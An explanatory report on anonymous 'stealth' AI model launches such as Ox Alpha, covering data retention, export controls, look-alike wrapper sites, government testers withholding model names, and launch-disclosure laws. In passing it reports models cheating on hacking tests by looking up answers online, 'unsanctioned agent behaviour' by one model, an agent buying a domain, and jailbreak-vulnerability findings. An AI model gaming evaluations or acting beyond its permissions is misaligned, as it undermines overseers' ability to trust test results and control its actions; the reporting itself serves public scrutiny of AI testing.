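OpenCode also had a general policy for its model service, Zen. As of February 2026, it wrote that it hosted all Zen models in the United States and that providers didn't keep users' data or train on it, with some exceptions. If Ox Alpha came under this policy, it was presumably one of the exceptions. Z.ai later said it had run every request on Chinese-made chips, and a Chinese company seems unlikely to have built such a cluster in the United States.

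After the reveal, OpenRouter added a note to its old listing confirming that Z.ai had kept the prompts and replies but did not use them for training. The note gives no date for deleting them.

The provider's identity also mattered because of US export restrictions. On 16 January 2025, the US Commerce Department put Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, on its Entity List of foreign organizations to which US exports are restricted. It said the companies it was adding advanced China's military modernization through their AI research. Huawei, Hygon and Moore Threads, which made the chips that ran Ox Alpha, are also on the list, according to Exame.

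The listing restricts what Americans may send to Zhipu, though it doesn't forbid them to use its models. Sending the company unpublished software can count as an export, so a US business that gave Ox Alpha its private source code might have needed legal advice that it had no reason to ask for. Many companies would also have refused on principle to send code to a firm on the list, but they couldn't make that choice without knowing who ran the model. The Next Web argued that European businesses couldn't use the model for real work at all, because data protection law requires a contract with a named processor.

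### OpenRouter's stealth agreement

OpenRouter has updated the contract for its anonymous models since Ox Alpha. The current version dates from 14 September 2026, and people accept it by using any model on the stealth page.

OpenRouter writes that it provides access free of charge "in consideration for the provision of your User Content", meaning that users get access in exchange for their text. Users give OpenRouter a permanent licence, which they can't withdraw, to their prompts and the model's replies. OpenRouter may store, use and distribute the text to run and improve its service. If the listing for a model discloses training, OpenRouter may also pass the text to that model's provider, which may use it only to train, evaluate and improve the same model.

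This is clearer than in August, because a provider's right to train now depends on the listing. The same clause limits what the provider may do with the text. However, the agreement does not require OpenRouter or the provider ever to reveal the provider's name. Users have to rely on OpenRouter to check whether the provider is respecting the limits.

People who don't want a provider to train on their text have to avoid any model whose listing discloses training. The agreement has no setting that lets them use such a model but opt out of training.

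Users also promise that they have permission from everyone whose information is in the text they submit, including permission for training where it applies. They may not submit health or financial information, or information about children under 13. A programmer who lets an agent read a whole project could easily break these rules by accident, since test files and databases often contain customers' details.

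Another clause forbids users to "publicly disseminate confidential technical information regarding the performance" of a stealth model. The agreement does not define "confidential", so the clause could cover only information that a provider has shared privately with a tester, or it could also cover benchmark scores. A company whose model did badly would have a reason to prefer the broader reading. OpenRouter's practice suggests the narrower one, because it publishes the speed and reliability of its stealth models and has asked people to post feedback about them. But the vague wording could still discourage people from publishing independent scores, which are among the few things users can use to judge an unnamed model.

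The agreement also forbids users from reverse engineering a stealth model. This rule seems to concern obtaining source code, so counting tokens is probably allowed.

### Eighty look-alike websites

Hiding the developer's identity also made the developer easier to impersonate. Between 20 and 26 August, Netcraft, a security company that tracks online fraud, found 80 newly registered domains with "oxalpha" or "ox-alpha" in their names.

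Ox Alpha had no official chat website. People had to use it through OpenRouter or OpenCode, which suit programmers but not everyone else. Other people set up chat pages that looked as if they came from the developer. On the day of the reveal, one of these was the first Google result for the model's name. One site invited visitors to "paste an entire codebase, a 500-page spec, or a week of transcripts".

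These sites were mostly wrappers, meaning pages that pass a visitor's request to the real model and pass the answer back. The visitor gets a genuine reply and has no reason to suspect anything, while the site's owner can read and copy everything that passes through. When the free version of Ox Alpha stopped working on 26 August, the wrappers stopped too, which helped Netcraft work out that they weren't running the model themselves. At least one was working again by the time Netcraft published its findings.

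A company can normally ask the firms that register and host websites to take down sites impersonating its product, but it has to show that it owns the name. Z.ai couldn't show that it owned "Ox Alpha" without revealing that it had made the model. For those six days, nobody else could prove that a site was genuine or fake either.

Netcraft counted domain registrations, not harm, and its count includes no reports of stolen code. Some of the 80 domains may have belonged to speculators or fans, or never had a working site. Netcraft also earns money by getting fraudulent sites taken down, so it has a financial interest in the problem. Still, its explanation of why the impersonators were safe follows from how a hidden-name launch works. New products with public names also attract imitators, but their makers can complain.

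OpenRouter was in a better position to act than Netcraft suggests. Under its September agreement, users may not give other people access to a stealth model or hide OpenRouter's involvement, and OpenRouter may suspend those who do. It could therefore cut off the accounts behind wrapper sites without anyone revealing who made the model. The sites could stay online, but they would lose most of their appeal without the model.

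### Scores with no owner

People trying an unnamed model also have to judge its quality without the developer's own test results. In Ox Alpha's first days, much of the excitement came from a developer named Ben Davis, who ran it on ten tasks from DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. It scored above 80%, while Claude Fable 5 scored 65% and GPT-5.6 Sol 52% on the same tasks, so a free model of unknown origin seemed to have beaten the best American ones.

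Davis warned at the time that ten tasks were too few to rely on. When he ran the full set, Ox Alpha scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol at its medium setting, SiliconANGLE reported. Chance alone could explain the drop. Ox Alpha solved about 63% of the larger set, and a model with that long-run success rate would solve at least eight out of ten such tasks more than a fifth of the time.

This can happen to any new model, and Davis corrected his result within days. With a named model, though, people can compare an early score with the developer's figures and with the model's predecessors. Ox Alpha's users had only each other's impressions, some of which came from people with an interest in its success. Patrick Collison, for example, praised the model around the time of news that his company, Stripe, was buying OpenRouter for more than $7 billion, according to 24 Канал, though his praise may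 well have been sincere. After the reveal, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 57 points on its index, level with GPT-5.6 Terra, so it was strong for its price, though not the leader it had seemed to be in its first weekend.

### The case for letting people take the risk

Nobody had to use Ox Alpha, since plenty of named models could do the same work, some of them also free or nearly free. The people trying it were mostly programmers, who know what it means to send code to a server. OpenRouter put the word "stealth" next to the model's name and told users, right below the description, that the provider had chosen to remain anonymous and would keep their text. Many people learn less than this about the named products they use every day, whose terms are usually several clicks away. Even The Next Web, which advised Europeans to test the model "with nothing that matters", accepted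 that a stealth launch is a legitimate way to benchmark a model.

OpenRouter replaces users' identities with scrambled identifiers (known as hashes), so the provider can't simply look up who sent what. This protects a hobbyist asking general questions quite well. It protects a company much less, because the text itself can reveal who sent it. Source code, for example, often includes the names of the company and its staff, and sometimes passwords. OpenRouter also forbids providers to identify users from the content of their text, but users can't enforce that ban themselves against a company whose name they don't know.

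The argument that use is voluntary is strongest for the person who typed the request. It doesn't apply to the customers whose records were in the project folder, or to visitors to a wrapper site who never saw OpenRouter's label. Under the September agreement, the user is responsible for getting those customers' permission. Few users could do this properly, because they would have to ask customers to share their information with a company the user couldn't name.

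Most of these risks are small for someone who follows Netcraft's advice to treat an unnamed model like any other software of unknown origin. That means trying it on code that is already public or that nobody would miss, not on private projects. An agent also shouldn't get passwords or payment details. The developer whose agent bought a domain must have given it one of these in some form.

Users have more choice once they learn who made a model. Since 26 August, anyone who likes GLM-5.3-Flash but doesn't want to send text to Z.ai has been able to use another company's copy, or run the model on their own machines if they have about 386 gigabytes of graphics memory. The people who tried Cypher Alpha in July 2025 never got that choice. They still don't know who received their text, so they can't ask the company to delete it.

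## When and why do governments withhold the names of AI models?

People who tried Cypher Alpha didn't know whose model they were using. Government testers normally know whose model they are testing, but they sometimes publish their findings without naming it. Often the model hasn't been released yet, and the tester keeps its name confidential for the developer until launch. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also withheld the names of models that were already publicly available, and the US government has not disclosed which companies take part in its newest testing scheme.

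### Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow

AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, published its first test results in May 2024, just before an international AI summit in Seoul. AISI (2024) called the five models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, and said only that "major labs" had released them. The models answered more than 600 expert-written chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. Several solved hacking exercises meant for high-school students but struggled with university-level ones. All the models it tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to break its safety rules.

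AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) said the models the institute tested that April were already publicly available, so withholding their names did not protect a launch. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers couldn't tell whether the institute had tested the latest versions. That matters for jailbreaks because a developer may already have fixed a weakness found in an older version.

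Some press coverage was also more certain than the results justified. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* described the vulnerable models as four of the "most used" chatbots. That may be true, but only the institute and perhaps the developers could check it.

The progress report also mentioned an earlier test of a then-unreleased frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time). AISI gave neither the model's name nor the test results.

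### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI again withheld names in December 2025, when its *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarized two years of tests on more than 30 systems. AISI wrote in an appendix, "We do not label specific models or companies." It explained that it wanted to show broad trends, "not to benchmark or compare specific models or developers".

This explains why AISI didn't need to name the models, but not what harm naming them would have done. A chart of progress over time would show the same trend if its points were labelled with model names. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives transparency and public trust as the publication's purpose, but no reason for leaving the names out.

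AISI did name some companies when it had something good to report. It cited two safety methods, OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, as examples of better safeguards. It named no company when it wrote that some recent systems were still vulnerable to "basic and widely accessible jailbreaks".

The missing names also make one of its best-known findings hard to interpret. An expert needed ten minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across many harmful biology requests on one leading system, and more than seven hours on another, "Model B", released six months later. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between "model generations".

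If one company made both systems, it improved its safeguards a great deal in six months. If two companies made them, part of the gap could be a lasting difference between a careful developer and a careless one. AISI found that safeguards varied widely between companies, which makes the second reading plausible, but readers can't tell which is right.

### American tests that the public can't see

In May 2026, NIST announced how many evaluations the US testing centre, CAISI, had completed, but didn't list them. In the same announcement, NIST said that CAISI's agreements with developers allowed testing in classified settings, and that experts from other agencies could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Classified settings let the government use test material that it can't show to a company or the public, but the results are then likely to stay secret too.

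CAISI soon removed the announcement after White House officials told it to, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. In June, officials also told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order. The story relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said CAISI was still testing models internally.

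President Trump had signed that order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It directs officials to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any compulsory licence.

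The US government finished the details of its framework for testing AI models in August but has not published them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). This is more secretive than AISI's approach, because readers of AISI's 2024 results knew that five models had been through a particular set of tests. Under the American framework, the public doesn't know the rules or whose models the government has examined.

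Protect Democracy, a US nonprofit, sued on 1 September for disclosure of the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the framework. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the government was now deciding which companies could release their products. That claim goes further than the text of the order, which makes participation voluntary, though a company may find it hard to refuse a government that can restrict its exports.

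Two weeks later the government handed over 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who received a copy, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The White House later declined to produce key documents despite reaching an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

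CAISI has since been renamed CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. By November the centre had no permanent leader, and former officials said the White House had asked its staff to report to it informally, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Critics quoted in the article worried that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice such changes if the centre published nothing.

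The centre still publishes its methods, though it has stopped publishing its findings about particular models. On 24 November it asked for public comments on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) describes the guide.

### When testers do use names

Both institutes have also published plenty of results under models' real names. The table compares the main cases.

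| Evaluation | Had the developer announced the model when the results came out? | Did it compare several developers? | Did the tester name the model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, model tested before release, early 2024 | Unclear | No | No |
| AISI, five models, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| CAISI, DeepSeek and American models, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AISI, *Frontier AI Trends Report*, December 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
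| AISI, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| CAISI, unreleased models, by May 2026 | No | Unknown | No |
| AISI, GPT-6 Astra, autumn 2026 | Yes, though AISI tested it earlier | No | Yes |

No tester in these cases named a model before its developer had announced it. After the announcement, AISI seems to name the model when it writes about one developer's product, as in its evaluation of GPT-5.5's hacking abilities, and to remove the names when it compares models from several developers. AISI has not published this as a rule, and it may have become more open since 2025.

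A model's nationality doesn't explain whether the US government names it. In September 2025, CAISI evaluated three DeepSeek models and four American ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and NIST named all seven. The centre warned that DeepSeek's security weaknesses could put developers, consumers and US national security at risk, so it had a political reason to name the Chinese models. But in another post, NIST named the models that had solved hacking exercises by finding the answers online. CAISI caught OpenAI's GPT-5 doing this three times and its o3 once, and did not catch DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models.

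The developer's consent probably matters more. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI could test them without asking. To test an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards switched off, a government needs the developer's help, and the developer can set conditions. AISI didn't need permission to test public models in April 2024 either, but it was trying to persuade the same few companies to share their unreleased models, which gave it a reason not to embarrass them.

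Even a report that names the model can omit which version was tested. In May 2026 AISI reported that a "newer" version of Mythos Preview had completed both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks, one in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. A customer with access to Mythos Preview couldn't tell from that description whether they had the same version.

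### Four reasons for leaving names out

Commercial confidentiality is a good reason for secrecy before a launch. Competitors could learn from a name on a government website that a product exists and roughly when to expect it. Trump's order allows for this by making early access subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure terms. But secrecy loses most of its value once the developer launches the model, and a tester could publish the name the next day. A developer that abandons a model, however, may never want to admit that it existed.

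National security is a good reason for hiding how a test works. AISI withheld details of its most dangerous tasks because they could help someone misuse a model. Hiding a model's name is a separate decision. The best argument for it is that if a list ranked named models by how easily their safeguards fail to block instructions for a biological weapon, an attacker would know which model to try first. AISI doesn't give this reason for omitting names, though it may have considered it.

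The argument for withholding names is weakest for the models with the worst protection. If a publicly known trick works on a model, an attacker can find that out in an afternoon by trying a few models, while an ordinary customer probably never will. The argument also doesn't apply to results unrelated to safeguards, such as how well a model answers science questions.

A columnist in Semafor's *View* accepted part of the American case for secrecy. Knowing in advance what new models can do in a cyberattack could give the government a strategic advantage, which it would want to keep private. But he also noted that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety in secret, and that hiding the whole process doesn't inspire confidence. Both points can be right, because the government could disclose which models it had tested and when, while keeping what it learned about attacks secret.

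A third possible reason is that a government doesn't want to seem to endorse a product, though neither institute gives this reason in the publications discussed here. Buyers could easily read a named ranking from AISI as official advice, even though the institute warns that its results are snapshots and may not reflect how a model performs in practice. Withholding names can't fully prevent the appearance of endorsement, because developers cite the tests in documents they control. OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list weaknesses that AISI found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

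The fourth reason is that testers rely on the companies' goodwill. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, objected in May 2024, days before the colour-coded results came out, that AISI could get access to models only if the companies agreed, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. AISI had tested earlier Anthropic models before their release, but not this one. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model, though it had given access to similar American organizations. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of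 its public release.

Nobody has confirmed why Anthropic did this. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked it to, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, an account of the Financial Times report in the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika. The suspicion was plausible because the United States had temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June. Anthropic declined to comment, but it had said the previous week that it was working with the US government to widen access for partners at home and abroad.

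AISI had also recently published a post about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, using the model's real name. No source reports that Anthropic was punishing the institute for bad publicity, and the new model's restriction to vetted American organizations fits the suspicion about Washington better.

The dispute soon widened. On 25 September, Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that neither company would reportedly let AISI test its new models, which would be Anthropic's second refusal within a month. OpenAI's break with AISI, at least, does not seem to have lasted. On 1 December, AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra and its successor in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), having run both models with their safeguards off, which normally requires the developer's cooperation.

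AISI had no legal power to demand access to Mythos 5.1. The public had no official way to learn that AISI hadn't tested the model, and found out because officials talked to a newspaper. If AISI had kept a public, dated list of the models it tested, anyone could have noticed that Mythos 5.1 was missing. The list wouldn't have needed to include results.

The United States has a different gap, because its framework reportedly covers the most capable closed models but excludes open ones (Campus Technology, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Open models are the easiest to test without permission and to discuss by name. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek were also about open models, but the public can't expect more such reports while the centre isn't publishing.

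### Models that governments use themselves

Governments also buy AI, and their disclosure rules mostly concern what they use it for. In the United States, the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires federal agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses. The agencies publish these inventories, though the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to. British government departments publish records of some of their software under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard.

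Both systems are organized by task or tool, so a citizen may learn that an office uses AI to summarize letters without learning which model or version it uses. The supplier may also replace that model after the office files its entry. The office itself might not know which model it is using. Cursor didn't at first tell customers that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model, and a government department that bought a similar product wouldn't have been told either.

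Trump's June order could widen this gap. It tells the Department of Homeland Security to help federal agencies, states, and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Those operators include rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities. The NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models are "covered," and the order doesn't require anyone to publish the list. A hospital would presumably know the name of the product it received, but its patients might not, and the test results might stay hidden from both.

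Governments have reasonable grounds for withholding some model names. An attacker who knows exactly which model protects a power company's network can practise against the same model at home. That argument is much weaker for software that drafts letters or sorts benefit claims, where the people affected have more use for the name than an attacker does.

### What names would change

Findings about AI models are hard to act on when the models aren't named. For example, staff at a school choosing a chatbot might read in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* that some systems are far easier to jailbreak than others, but they couldn't tell which ones to avoid. Choosing the most capable model wouldn't help much, since AISI found that differences in capability explained only about 10% of the differences in how well models resisted attacks.

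The same problem affects people who use chatbots for political questions. AISI estimated that 13% of eligible UK voters had used AI to research the 2024 election. In its experiments, one kind of instruction made models more persuasive but less accurate, and "Model A" and "Model C" lost more accuracy than "Model B". Voters would want to know which of these they had used. AISI refers readers to a separate paper for details, but few voters will look there.

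Withholding names also weakens the pressure on developers. Journalists and customers can't tell which companies to question about poor safeguards, or which to credit for spending heavily on good ones. AISI tells developers privately what it finds, and they have fixed weaknesses as a result. Anonymous testing therefore still makes products safer, but the public has to take that on trust.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, argued for publishing in a letter to two White House officials, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026). He wrote that open findings help researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The reports could not have helped businesses in this way without naming DeepSeek.

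Compulsory naming could still have a drawback for the public. If a developer knew that every test would end in a named public report, it might refuse to share unreleased models or versions with the safeguards removed, and neither AISI nor its American counterpart could force it to. Testers would then see a model only when everyone else did, too late for the developer to fix a serious flaw before launch.

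The record so far suggests that developers tolerate more openness than this fear implies. In June 2026, OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, after the centre had publicly named GPT-5 as a model that looked up answers to the centre's tests. OpenAI also gave AISI early access to GPT-6 Astra after the institute had published results that named GPT-5.5. Both examples come from one company, and neither shows how a developer would react to a report that could delay a launch.

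A naming rule could avoid most of the drawbacks by treating released and unreleased models differently. Testers can buy access to models already on sale, so a developer that objected to being named couldn't stop the work. For unreleased models, testers could withhold the name until launch, and withhold a particular jailbreak until the developer had fixed it. AISI already comes close to this when it writes about one model at a time. But it omits names from its side-by-side comparisons, which would be more useful to someone choosing between models.

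## What must be disclosed before a launch, and does an anonymous preview count as one?

Most legal disclosure duties for AI models begin when the developer releases the model, so whether they apply to an anonymous preview depends on how each law defines a release. California and New York exclude access that a developer gives mainly to develop or evaluate a model. The European Union's definition includes models supplied free of charge. China's rules cover services offered to the public in China. None of these laws mentions codenames, and no court appears to have decided whether an anonymous preview is a release.

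### California's exception for testing

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures from developers of the most advanced models, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley. It applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, counting any later fine-tuning by the same developer.

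California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The report must give the developer's web address, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators in them. A system card can serve as the report.

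SB 53 defines "deploy" to mean "make a frontier model available to a third party for use", or for modification, copying or combination with other software. It excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". Without that exclusion, a developer would have to publish a report before letting an outside laboratory check the model for dangers.

The exclusion doesn't specify whose purpose counts. Z.ai said it released Ox Alpha to test the system and collect feedback, and if the developer's purpose decides the matter, nearly any free preview could qualify. But the users mostly wanted to get programming work done, and judged by their purpose, a preview on a router is a deployment. A court would probably look at how many people had access, for how long, and whether the developer studied the results. Both sides could cite OpenRouter's stealth agreement,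 because users get a working model and the provider gets text it may use to improve that model.

If a preview did count as deployment, the developer could still try to keep the codename secret. The report doesn't have to include the model's name, and the developer may redact details to protect trade secrets as long as it describes and justifies the redactions. But the report has to be on the developer's own website and give a release date, so anyone comparing that date with OpenRouter's new listings could link the report to the codenamed model within minutes.

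If a preview doesn't count as deployment, the developer wouldn't have to give anyone a risk summary beforehand, though it would have to report certain serious incidents during the preview. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, but a preview open to thousands of people outside the company isn't internal use.

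Many hidden-name models are probably too small for the law to matter. A common rule of thumb estimates training calculations as

6 × parameters in use at one time × tokens of training text

GLM-5.3-Flash uses 18 billion parameters at a time, so it would have needed about 930 trillion tokens of training text to reach SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers who disclose their token counts have typically reported tens of trillions. This estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which can add a lot, but the gap is more than tenfold. Ox Alpha was therefore very likely outside SB 53, even if an anonymous preview counts as deployment.

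### New York's register

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026 that copies much of California's law. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) has the same definition of "deploy" and the same exclusion, so previews will raise the same question in both states.

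New York also requires developers to register. According to Cooley, a company above the $500 million line may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement giving its corporate names, New York addresses, certain owners and contacts. Because the duty covers development and operation, a company can't avoid it by calling a preview a test. But the statement identifies companies, not models, so the regulator could have a developer on file and still not know which codename belonged to it.

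New York's frontier AI law doesn't require Arena or OpenRouter to register or report for other companies' models, though the platforms are often the only outsiders who know who made an unnamed one. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only host other developers' models, or build on them, are not frontier developers.

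Neither state can stop a launch on safety grounds. The original version of New York's law prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended version dropped the ban. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. In New York, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

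### The EU's wider definition

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a developer "places on the market" a general-purpose AI model when it first makes the model available in the EU. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". The Act's introductory notes list APIs among the ways to do this. Offering a model through a router that accepts EU users can therefore count as supplying it in the EU, even if access is free.

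A developer's better argument is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines that phrase only for AI systems, meaning finished applications, so it is unclear how the exclusion applies to a model on its own. The exemption also ends once the model is on the market, and a public preview may be what puts it there. A test with a developer's own staff is clearly exempt, but Space Bunny Alpha's 26-day public trial would be hard to fit within the exemption.

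If a preview puts a model on the EU market, the developer must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the material it used in training. The European Commission's template for that summary starts with the names of the provider and the model, so publishing it would end the model's anonymity.

Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before they supply the model. The Act exempts open models from this unless they pose "systemic risk", its term for dangers from the most capable models. GLM-5.3-Flash was closed during the six days before its reveal. Z.ai published the weights on the day of the reveal, so it could use the exemption from then on.

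The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. By the same rule of thumb, Ox Alpha would have needed about 93 trillion tokens of training text to reach that threshold, so it probably fell short, though reinforcement learning makes this less certain. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that its model will reach it, whether or not it releases the model. A developer following this rule would therefore often have told the Commission about a model before the public saw even its codename.

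The Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories whose models are classed as posing systemic risk send the Commission's AI Office a report on those risks by the time they place the model on the market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The full report goes to the regulator, not the public, so a developer could in principle file it for a codenamed preview without publicly revealing who made the model. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power under the Act to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

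### China's filing rules

China's interim measures, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. In April 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China also told providers to display the name and filing number of the model behind an app, either prominently or on its product page. That rule would make it difficult to launch a model under a hidden name on a Chinese consumer app.

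The same measures exclude companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. This probably explains how Z.ai, Xiaomi and MiniMax could run anonymous previews on OpenRouter, an American service. If enough people in mainland China used such a preview, the authorities might argue that the company was offering it to the public there. The measures also let the authorities block foreign services that break the rules, but a block would affect OpenRouter more than the developer.

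### What is in force in Washington in December 2026

No US federal law requires developers to show a model to the government before release, and the scheme in the June White House order is voluntary. An earlier draft had a 90-day review window, which officials cut to 30 days after industry objected, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026).

The order assumes that the government sees a model first, followed by "trusted partners", organizations selected for early access. An anonymous public preview during that period would defeat the purpose, since anyone could use the model while officials were still assessing it. It is hard to know whether the detailed framework forbids this, because officials intended to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Even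 those companies may not have a copy. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials presented the final version at a meeting in early August and didn't let people scan or photograph it.

For a few weeks in June, the government had a much stronger tool in export controls. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreigner, anywhere, access to its Mythos and Fable models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

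The legal basis was doubtful. The department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, as opposed to its weights or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown argued that this suggested lawmakers thought the department didn't already have that power.

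The department withdrew the order on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* describes how a legal technology company sued over the order but dropped the case once access returned. So no court ruled on whether access to a model is an export.

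If it were, an American developer would need a licence for a worldwide anonymous preview of a controlled model. The developer also couldn't tell which users were foreigners, because OpenRouter hides users' identities from developers. That isn't the rule as of December 2026, but the June order is a precedent.

The more recent federal measures are voluntary or unfinished. On 29 September, major technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, internal teams to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On 3 December, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX to set dates. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum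 internal standards by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported. None of these steps involves telling the public which company made a model.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and its chairman has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. A "stealth" label is probably not deceptive, since users can see that the provider is hiding its name. A false promise not to keep users' text could be deceptive, so the conflict between OpenRouter's and OpenCode's descriptions of Ox Alpha could have legal consequences.

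Congress could also override the state laws. A House draft published in June 2026 would bar states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework for frontier AI proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode too much state law. It was only a discussion draft, and California's law remains in force.

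### Who controls the users' text

Hidden names conflict most directly with data protection law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a "controller" decides why and how to use personal data, while a "processor" handles it on a controller's instructions. A provider that keeps people's prompts to improve its own model is probably a controller. Article 13 requires a controller to tell people its identity and contact details when it collects their data. It has no exception for short tests, and the GDPR covers free services offered from abroad to people in the EU.

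OpenRouter and the provider could argue that OpenRouter collects the data and the hidden provider only receives it. A controller may describe recipients by category, and "an AI developer that has chosen to stay anonymous" is arguably a category. But in January 2023, in a case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that controllers must normally identify the actual recipients to people who ask. The controller has a month to answer and can take longer in complex cases. For a six-day preview like Ox Alpha, the reply could easily arrive after the reveal. For Cypher Alpha, whose maker seems never to have come forward, a European user could in principle still ask OpenRouter, if OpenRouter can link the stored text to that user.

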